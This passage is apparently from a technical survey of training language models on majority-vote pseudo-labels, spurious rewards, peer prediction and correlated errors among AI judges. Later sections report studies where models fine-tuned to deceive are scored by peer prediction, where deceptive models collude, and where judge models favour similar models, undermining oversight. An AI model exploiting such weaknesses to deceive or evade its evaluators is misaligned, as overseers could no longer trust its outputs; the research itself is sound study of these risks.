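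$$\cos(G_{\text{mv}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R_\perp^2}}$$

For example, if the gold update goes 10 units north and the majority-vote update goes 8 north and 2 east, then $\beta$ and $R_\perp$ are both 0.2 and the cosine is 0.97. Shrinkage alone only slows learning, much like a smaller step size, whereas misdirection changes what the model learns.

The amount of misdirection depends on how the errors add up. If 256 vectors of length 1 have unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 16. If they share a direction even slightly, with an average cosine of 0.022 between pairs, the sum has a length of about 41. Wilson and colleagues measured this average cosine among the gold gradients of Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems where the majority was right.

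For a batch of $B$ problems, of which a share $\varepsilon$ have wrong majority labels, they derive

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of the sideways errors and the gold gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ are their alignments. Suppose that 40% of the labels are wrong, the lengths are equal, $\rho_g$ is 0.022, the batch has 256 problems and there is no shrinkage. The denominator is $1 + 255 \times 0.022 = 6.61$. If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e$ is zero, so

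$$R_\perp^2 = \frac{0.4}{6.61} = 0.061, \qquad \cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.061}} = 0.971$$

The update is only about 14 degrees off, although two labels in five are wrong. If the errors have an alignment of 0.045 instead, the numerator is $1 + 101.4 \times 0.045 = 5.56$, which gives

$$R_\perp^2 = 0.4 \times \frac{5.56}{6.61} = 0.337, \qquad \cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.337}} = 0.865$$

That is about 30 degrees off. The same calculation for other batch sizes gives these cosines:

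| Problems in the batch | Unrelated errors | Errors with alignment 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.899 | 0.856 |
| 256 | 0.971 | 0.865 |
| 2,048 | 0.996 | 0.868 |
| Limit for very large batches | 1 | 0.868 |

Larger batches reduce the effect of unrelated errors because the gold signal grows faster than those errors do. Shared errors grow as fast as the signal, so increasing the batch size doesn't close the gap they cause.

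### Measurements on five models

To find out which case applies in practice, Wilson and colleagues computed the majority-vote and gold updates from the same rollouts. Most of each gradient is specific to its own problem, so even two gold updates from different problems are far from parallel, and a cosine of 1 would be too strict a benchmark. The team therefore split the problems into halves and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. The last column of the table estimates the cosine between the two average updates, corrected for the limited number of problems. Sampling error can push this estimate slightly above 1.

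| Model | Gold and gold | Majority vote and gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The agreement is close for the Qwen3 models, but the intervals for the two Llama models are too wide to rule out a difference of about 20 degrees.

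These comparisons leave out problems where every rollout got the same gold reward, because gold training learns nothing from them, but majority voting often still updates the model on these problems. Including them for Qwen3-4B-Base hardly changed the corrected cosine, but misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's length. The result therefore describes the average direction, and a single real update can be much noisier.

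The errors had almost no shared direction. In Qwen3-4B-Base, their alignment on problems with wrong majorities was 0.0002, no higher than for a random reward. The alignment of gold gradients on the same problems was 0.0066.

This may also explain how training only on wrong answers can help. If the errors share no direction, gradients from wrong votes must contain roughly the same shared part as gold gradients. The measurements don't identify this part. One guess is that rollouts with a popular wrong answer are still more likely than the rest to finish, present an answer properly and follow a standard method, and that rewarding these behaviors helps on other problems. Something like this must have happened in the six-problem experiment, where each update came from a single problem, so its errors couldn't cancel against errors from other problems.

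Wilson and colleagues then corrupted gold labels on purpose, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they flipped rewards at random. In the other they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The corrected cosines with the gold update were:

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
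| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The length rule pushes the model towards shorter responses on every problem, and by 30% the update points slightly away from the gold one. Alignment with the gold update falls much more steeply than in the worked example, which assumed no shrinkage and left 60% of the problems untouched. Rewards based on confidence have a similar weakness, since they favor confident responses on every problem. The corrected cosine for self-certainty was 0.90 on this model and only 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B.

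Randomly flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the rewards makes the expected update $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the gold one, so flipping 30% leaves 40% of its length, and flipping 50% leaves nothing. Even when the update keeps the right direction, a full training run can still fail. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips, but that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%. They too conclude that the kind of error matters more than how common it is.

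### Why gold training still ends ahead

Training on votes produced a worse model than training on gold labels, even though the updates were similar. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, one with gold labels and one with votes. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 rose by 26.2 points with gold labels and 23.7 with votes. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 rollouts rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with gold labels, but only to 77.2% with votes.

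So voting mostly sharpened the model, in that its single answers caught up with its majority answers, which barely improved. But of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those (20%) had a right one afterwards. A comparison of two halves of the trained model's rollouts put the rate of change from chance alone at 7%. Three majority answers went from right to wrong. The model wasn't trained on any of these problems, so the corrections must have come from training on others.

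The sharpening theorem therefore still describes most of the gain in this run, but it is wrong as a limit on what voting can do. It assumes that the majority answer stays the same during training. He and colleagues checked this assumption by training on one problem at a time, so the whole update came from that problem. In a batch of 256, most of the update comes from other problems, and the majority answer sometimes changes.

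Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap with gold training, so ordinary misdirection within a batch is probably not the cause. Error that builds up over time is a better candidate. Across nine steps of the majority-vote run, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. Small shared errors could add up over a long run, but nine steps are too few to tell.

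The runs also lasted only 26 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues saw collapses on DAPO after hundreds of steps. A model that answers 0 to every problem is an extreme case of shared error, because every wrong label then pushes it towards the same answer. The gradient measurements don't rule out a later shift from unrelated errors to shared ones.

Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels from the original model worked about as well as fresh votes. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabeled the model's rollouts with the original model's majority answers. These labels were nearly as accurate as the current ones (33% correct, compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the gold update instead of 98%. The two findings may still be compatible. Since the shortfall was mostly shrinkage, fixed labels might only slow training, which a longer run could make up for.

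Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worst when the same mistake recurs across many problems, as with widely held misconceptions. They did not test this, but it follows from the formula. If a model had learned an outdated medical guideline, its wrong majority answers to hundreds of questions could all reinforce the same mistake, and adding more such questions would not help.

They also warn against revisiting the same problems until errors accumulate. He and colleagues did this in their 32-problem run without harming general accuracy. But average accuracy can hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lin and colleagues on three models trained by majority vote at test time. In that work, 21.6% of problems were lost and 0.7% were newly learned, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

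### Gains from random and wrong rewards

All of this assumes that a higher score means the reward contained some information about correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that it need not. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five different rewards:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
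| The original model's majority answer | +27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer, on problems chosen because the majority was wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the response | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from gold labels. But the effect depended heavily on the model, and Llama and OLMo2 models mostly barely changed or got worse with random and wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, gold labels were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

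Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it had no way to run it. Those responses were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random or wrong rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Making the model start every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

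Random rewards push each response up as often as down on average, so it is less clear how they could strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, while a token with a probability of 0.10 reaches its limit at 0.12. Clipping therefore restrains increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones, which favors what the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

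They suggest that wrong labels can help because many are close to the correct value, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound, and because a response must contain a readable answer to match any label. Both explanations would also fit the gains that He and colleagues got from wrong majority votes.

Another possible explanation is that the models had memorised the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark released later, both completed 0%. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding every incorrect answer quickly ruined the model's performance.

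*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers and traces them to particular layers of the network. But it treats every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, including any that the model really learned to solve.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree with both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because these studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

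Wrong labels have drawbacks even when scores rise. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found correct labels in a dataset whose labels were supposedly all wrong. After they removed these, a model trained on the wrong labels did 8–10% worse on math than one trained on correct labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, it also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when given several attempts at each, as one would expect if training had mainly narrowed its range of answers.

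In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues conclude that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The same doubt applies to many early successes of majority voting, which came from Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. It also applies to some extent to the corrected majorities. Wilson and colleagues checked that few of their test problems appeared in the reinforcement-learning data, but they did not check whether Qwen3 had seen them in pretraining. Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3. A training run with random rewards would have shown how many of the 13 problems would have been corrected anyway.

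## When agreement between separate judges is evidence of accuracy

Errors from different problems did little harm to majority-vote training as long as they had no shared direction. A similar condition determines how much we can learn from agreement between separate judges, whether people, medical tests or language models. If their mistakes are unrelated, their agreement is enough to work out how accurate each judge is without gold labels.

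### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose two judges label the same claims as true or false, and are right with probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$. Assume that each judge errs equally often on true and false claims, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

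Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives $4a_1a_2 - 2a_1 - 2a_2 + 1$, which factorises:

$$2A - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

Each factor measures how much better than chance a judge does. It is 0 for a judge who guesses, 1 for one who is always right and −1 for one who is always wrong.

Two judges are not enough, because there is one equation and two unknowns. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits two judges who are each right about 85% of the time. A third judge solves this. Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of claims, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Writing $b_i$ for $2a_i - 1$,

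$$b_1b_2 = 0.48, \qquad b_1b_3 = 0.32, \qquad b_2b_3 = 0.24$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $b_1^2 = 0.64$. If $b_1$ is 0.8, then $b_2$ is 0.6 and $b_3$ is 0.4, so the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But $b_1 = -0.8$ also works, and gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both solutions fit because reversing every judge's answers doesn't change which answers match. Contrast-Consistent Search has the same ambiguity between "true" and "false". Here, knowing that one of the judges does better than guessing is enough to choose between the two solutions.

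*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a more general method. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to revise the labels, and repeats. Observers may have different error rates on true and false claims, but the method still assumes that they err independently once the true label is fixed. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) uses agreement rates instead, and its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies on two real-world datasets.

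Now suppose all three judges are right on the same 70% of claims and make the same mistake on the other 30%. They agree every time, so all three products are 1, and the formula estimates each judge's accuracy as 100% (or 0%) when it is actually 70%.

A partial overlap inflates the estimate by less. Let $c$ be the covariance of two judges' errors, which is the probability that both are wrong minus what it would be if their errors were unrelated. Then

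$$2A - 1 = (2a_1-1)(2a_2-1) + 4c$$

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that the correlation between judges' errors is a separate unknown from their error rates, so neither determines the other. Three judges give three pairwise agreement rates but six unknowns: three accuracies and three covariances.

A fourth judge allows a partial check. If errors are unrelated, $b_1b_2 \times b_3b_4$ must equal $b_1b_3 \times b_2b_4$, and the equality would fail if two judges shared mistakes only with each other. It would still hold if all four judges were equally accurate and shared mistakes to the same degree.

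### Paying judges to agree

These calculations also assume that nobody is trying to raise the agreement rate. Peer prediction gives people a reason to try, because it pays them according to how their reports compare with other people's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 to get honest feedback when nobody can check it.

The simplest version, output agreement, gives each judge a reward of 1 if their two reports match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judges have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, and the answer is "yes" to half the questions. If both report honestly, each earns 0.74 on average. A judge who always says "yes" while the other stays honest earns only 0.5. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither judge can expect to earn more by changing strategy alone. But both judges always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, and it earns each of them 1, which is the same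 failure as when the rollouts all answered 0.

When one answer is much more common than the other, rewarding judges simply for matching may not even make honesty an equilibrium. Suppose 90% of restaurants are good and both judges are right 80% of the time. A judge who thinks a restaurant is bad should still expect about a 62% chance that the other will call it good, since most restaurants are good and the judge's own impression may well be wrong. An honest "bad" then earns an average reward of 0.38, and a dishonest "good" earns 0.62.

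Miller and colleagues deal with this by turning each judge's report into a forecast of the other judge's report. In the restaurant case, "good" becomes a forecast that the other judge has a 78% chance of saying "good", and "bad" becomes a forecast that the chance is 62%. They then set the payment with a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays the most on average when a forecast matches what the forecaster believes. A judge who thinks the restaurant is bad therefore does best by saying so. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this was the first mechanism to make honesty a strict equilibrium without anyone verifying the reports.

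It has two drawbacks. The designer must already know how the judges' observations are correlated, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes, because the forecasts depend on that correlation. And if all the other judges always say "good", a judge still gets the highest reward by saying "good" too.

### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

One repair scores judges across several questions. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) develops it for yes/no questions. The basic version rewards a judge for matching a peer on the same question, then subtracts the rate at which the judge's answers match the peer's answers to different questions.

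Two judges who always say "yes" match on every question, including unrelated ones, so they earn $1 - 1 = 0$. Honest judges match on half of the unrelated questions by chance and earn $0.74 - 0.5 = 0.24$. That is half the product of their edges, 0.8 and 0.6, so a judge whose accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 through laziness earns only 0.12. Dasgupta and Ghosh were mainly concerned with this incentive to make an effort.

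*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. In its Correlated Agreement mechanism, no strategy pays more in equilibrium than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the designer needs to know only which pairs of observations are positively or negatively correlated, not the full distribution. Another version estimates this from the reports, but its guarantee is slightly weaker.

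The guarantee assumes that judges can learn only one thing about each question. Suppose two students have to pass or fail their classmates' essays, and both pass the longer half. Their grades match on every essay and on half of the pairs of unrelated essays, so each student scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, more than twice what honest grading would score.

Another repair divides the reward for a match by how common the matching answer is. It also removes the advantage of a constant answer, and has the same weakness:

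| What both judges report | Matches only | Minus matches on unrelated questions | Divided by the answer's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their honest judgment | 0.74 | 0.24 | 1.48 |
| Always "yes" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An irrelevant feature, "yes" half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved that no payment formula can avoid this in general if it works without knowledge of how the judges' observations are distributed. Suppose judges could report either quality or length in equilibrium, and reporting length pays at least as well. Payments depend only on the reports, not on which of the two the designer wants, so there is always some situation in which the designer wants the one that pays no better. If judging quality also takes effort and noticing length does not, every judge prefers to report length.

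The proof shows only that such situations exist, not that they are common. In the table, an irrelevant feature beats honesty only if the judges agree on it more than 74% of the time. Judges would easily agree that often about an essay's length, but they might not about a vague impression of its style. The theorem also doesn't cover a designer who knows a good deal about the judges' observations.

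The judges' initial behavior also matters. Under plain matching, suppose one judge answers "yes" without looking on some share of the questions and is honest on the rest. The other judge still gets a higher reward from honesty unless that share exceeds 32%. A group that starts out honest might therefore stay honest, even though another equilibrium has a higher reward. Gao and colleagues cite mixed evidence from experiments with people, who reported honestly in three studies and colluded on uninformative answers in one. They prefer to compare some of the reports with those of a trusted evaluator, which brings in information from outside the group.

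### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models can make the same mistakes even when nothing rewards them for agreeing, because many of them learn from similar text with similar methods. Several research groups have measured how far their mistakes overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company picked the same wrong option more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

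Some of this is unsurprising, since a well-written multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will count as sharing an error, and accurate models would do this more often. But errors that models share because a wrong answer is tempting are just as much of a problem for anyone relying on the models to correct each other.

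Accurate models also agree more often simply because they are right more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. In the simplest version, which counts only whether each model is right or wrong, two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agreed on 91%, $\kappa$ would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version also uses the models' probabilities and treats different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, they too found that similarity between developers' models rose with capability.

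They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without a reference answer. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. Using a separate model as the judge therefore doesn't remove models' bias towards their own writing if the two models are similar.

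Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labeled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

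$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

At that level of correlation, the figure can't exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, however many judges are added. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right on about 94%. The Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

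Unanimity was still useful evidence of accuracy. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with about 63% of the rest. If their errors had been independent, however, they would have been right on 99.99% of the unanimous items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and treated the majority answer among the 100 people as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

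A panel can also do better than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for online shopping with 21 judges, each a model paired with a prompt. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

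Correlations of this size would make the agreement formula badly overestimate accuracy. Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of yes/no questions, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.39. Each pair would agree about 74% of the time, compared with 58% if the judges were independent, and the formula would put each judge's accuracy at about 85%.

None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. If the trend that Kim and Goel both found has continued, newer models overlap even more, but that is an extrapolation.

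### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to models that write long answers, where exact matches would be rare. One model's answer, the source, earns a score for how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer, the target:

$$\log P(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log P(\text{target})$$

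The second term has a similar effect to subtracting matches on unrelated questions, because an answer gets no credit for helping to predict what the expert could already predict. The expert can be small because it only has to predict text, not determine which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

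Three of the four models that supplied answers for this training were honest, so a reward for resembling the majority might have worked too. The team therefore also scored groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and groups from different model families. Peer prediction still distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones, and worked best when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. They reason that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and depends heavily on the source, so a misleading source does more harm.

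They also prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the proof assumes each model has a single private answer to report or distort, and can't coordinate on some other feature of the question. A second theorem drops the assumption that all the models start with the same beliefs, but requires a large and varied pool of models.

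Neither theorem covers collusion, and the experiments on it gave mixed results. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when one of the four models was deceptive, but the deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, the honest models usually scored higher, though less reliably when three of the four were deceptive.

The choice of expert also affects how well scores track ordinary correctness. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on tasks with gold labels and keeping the best. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Part of the reason may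 be that an answer repeating a popular misconception can help predict other answers that repeat it, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

### Training models on each other's answers

Co-RL, from August 2026, is based on the same hope and uses majority voting. Two models each answer a problem 12 times, and each model's most common answer becomes the pseudo-label for the other. Training is otherwise the same as in ordinary majority voting.

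Yunhao Yang, Yuexin Bian and colleagues, who developed Co-RL, analyse a simplified case with one problem and a single wrong answer. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that the two models answer correctly. A model training on its own votes ends up right if it starts above 0.5 and wrong if it starts below. Under Co-RL, both models end up right if

$$p_A + p_B > 1$$

and both end up wrong if the sum is below 1. Suppose model A starts at 0.2 and model B at 0.9. B's votes pull A up while A's votes pull B down, and A reaches 0.5 first because it started closer. From then on both votes favor the right answer, and both models improve. In effect, the model that is surer of its answer wins.

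The Co-RL paper presents this as an advantage because both models end up right from more starting points, but they also both end up wrong from more starting points. For example, with starting probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, Co-RL makes the second model wrong, though it would have stayed right if trained alone. If every pair of starting points were equally likely, the two methods would both average 50% accuracy. Co-RL is more accurate only if the model that is right tends to be more confident than the model that is wrong.

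In practice, it did perform better. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics, coding and science benchmarks after training only on mathematics problems. Each Qwen model trained with the Llama model of similar size, and one model in each pair received reworded problems.

| Model | Before training | Own majority votes | Co-RL | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
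| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Co-RL's average score overstates its advantage over training on gold labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, gold-label training gave better results on five of the seven benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, and Co-RL had the higher average mostly because of a seven-point lead on the science questions. Its lead over training on the model's own votes is more convincing. To match the amount of computation, the team trained both models separately on their own votes and then pooled their answers. The pooled Co-RL answers were still 2.0–3.1 points more accurate.

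Mathematics probably suits this method because a problem has many possible wrong answers, whereas two models that both get a yes/no question wrong always give the same answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both failed on 28.6% of a set of 500 problems, but they gave the same wrong answer on only 1.8%. They therefore agreed in about 6% of their joint failures, compared with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. Two samples from Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer in about 20% of their joint failures.

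The gain also seems to come from differences between the models. Across 12 training runs, the less the two models' majority answers agreed at the end, the more Co-RL improved on ordinary majority voting, with a correlation of 0.88. A weaker partner could still help. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained alongside the 3-billion-parameter version, but only 55.8% when the smaller model stayed fixed as its teacher.

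Co-RL remained stable in runs where ordinary majority voting collapsed late in training, and finished about 22 points higher on MATH-500. But two models that both answered 0 to every problem would still give each other full rewards. By the end of the runs, after two passes through the data, the two models' majority answers agreed on 60% of problems for the most varied pairs and 80% for pairs from the same family.

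## Adding a check from outside the model

Co-RL, like many other remedies for majority voting, adds no information about which answer is right. The table groups the main remedies by what they add and shows how each fares against a constant answer, a shortcut (always giving the last number in the question) and a confident mistake.

| Remedy | What it adds | Always 0 | Last number in the question | Confident mistake |
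|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for rare answers | Nothing about correctness | Discouraged, like any unanimous answer | Discouraged in the same way | Stays in the lead |
| Labels fixed before training | The original model's votes | Pays only where the stored label is 0 | Pays only where it matches the stored label | Reinforced |
| Softer votes | Nothing beyond the votes | Full reward | Full reward | Reinforced more slowly |
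| One model as solver and verifier | The model's reading of its own reasoning | Pays if the verifier approves | Pays if the verifier approves | Caught about half the time in one test |
| Checking a rule stated in the question | The rule | Fails a sound check | Fails a sound check | Fails a sound check |
| Formal proof | A proof of the translated answer | Pays only where Lean finds it provable | Pays only where Lean finds it provable | Earns nothing if the translation is right |

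### Paying for variety

Collapse removes variety, so an obvious remedy is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, added a bonus of $c\log(G/N)$ for an answer that $N$ of $G$ rollouts give. If seven of eight rollouts give the same answer, the eighth's bonus is larger than each of theirs by $c\log 7$, or about $1.95c$. The vote gives each of the seven a reward 1 higher than the eighth's, so the bonus outweighs the vote when $c$ is above about 0.51.

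This holds if the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The division widens the gap between the majority and the dissenter from 1 to about 3.02, so a bonus added afterwards outweighs that gap only if $c$ is above 1.55.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems, counting a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples. After 200 steps of ordinary majority voting, 66–79% of the tracked problems had collapsed. With $c = 0.6$, at most 2% had collapsed when the bonus was added before the division, compared with 62–77% when the same bonus was added after it.

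The bonus prevented collapse but erased nearly all the accuracy that voting had gained. Single answers were right 35.4% of the time before training, 48.1% after training with ordinary voting and 36.5% with the bonus. However, the right answer appeared at least once in 32 samples on 71.0% of problems with the bonus, compared with 56.1% without it. That would be valuable given a good way to pick the right sample. When a separate reward model chose the sample, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, both lower than the untrained model's 60.3%.

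Hwang and Hwang also prove that, on a single problem, a reward that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is most probable. A larger bonus shrinks a wrong answer's majority but leaves that answer the most probable. Changing the order requires something that distinguishes between the answers, such as a verifier or the influence of other problems through shared parameters.

Ding rewarded a small network for spreading its answers evenly across a batch. This stopped one answer from taking over, but the network could then collapse in another way unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still suffered. The last-number shortcut shows how this could happen, since it gives different answers to questions that end in different numbers.

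Setting the labels before training and leaving them unchanged is a better defence against constant answers, and it kept Shafayat and colleagues' runs stable. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) does this for models that mark out objects in video, where a model can produce consistent outputs by marking nothing.

### Softer votes

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, keep the voting but change it in three ways:

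1. Each distinct answer serves as a pseudo-label, and more common answers get more weight.
2. If no answer has at least three of the 16 votes, every rollout gets a penalty.
3. Problems on which the original model agreed with itself count for more. These weights stay fixed during training.

Suppose ten rollouts answer 12 and six answer 15. If the weighting curve peaks at full agreement and has a width of 0.5, the two answers get weights of about 62% and 38%. Because they pull in opposite directions, the update still favors 12 but only about a quarter as strongly as a majority vote would. This leaves more time for the right answer to recover, but the rule does nothing to favor it. The third change also gives extra weight to the original model's most confident mistakes. A model that always answered 0 would avoid the penalty entirely.

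RESTRAIN still produced good benchmark results. After training with it on 14,000 DAPO problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for majority voting and 51.4% for gold labels. Gold labels averaged 2.9 points higher on the four mathematics benchmarks, but RESTRAIN made up most of that difference with a seven-point lead on a science test. With a second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B, gold labels scored 39.6% and RESTRAIN 35.8%.

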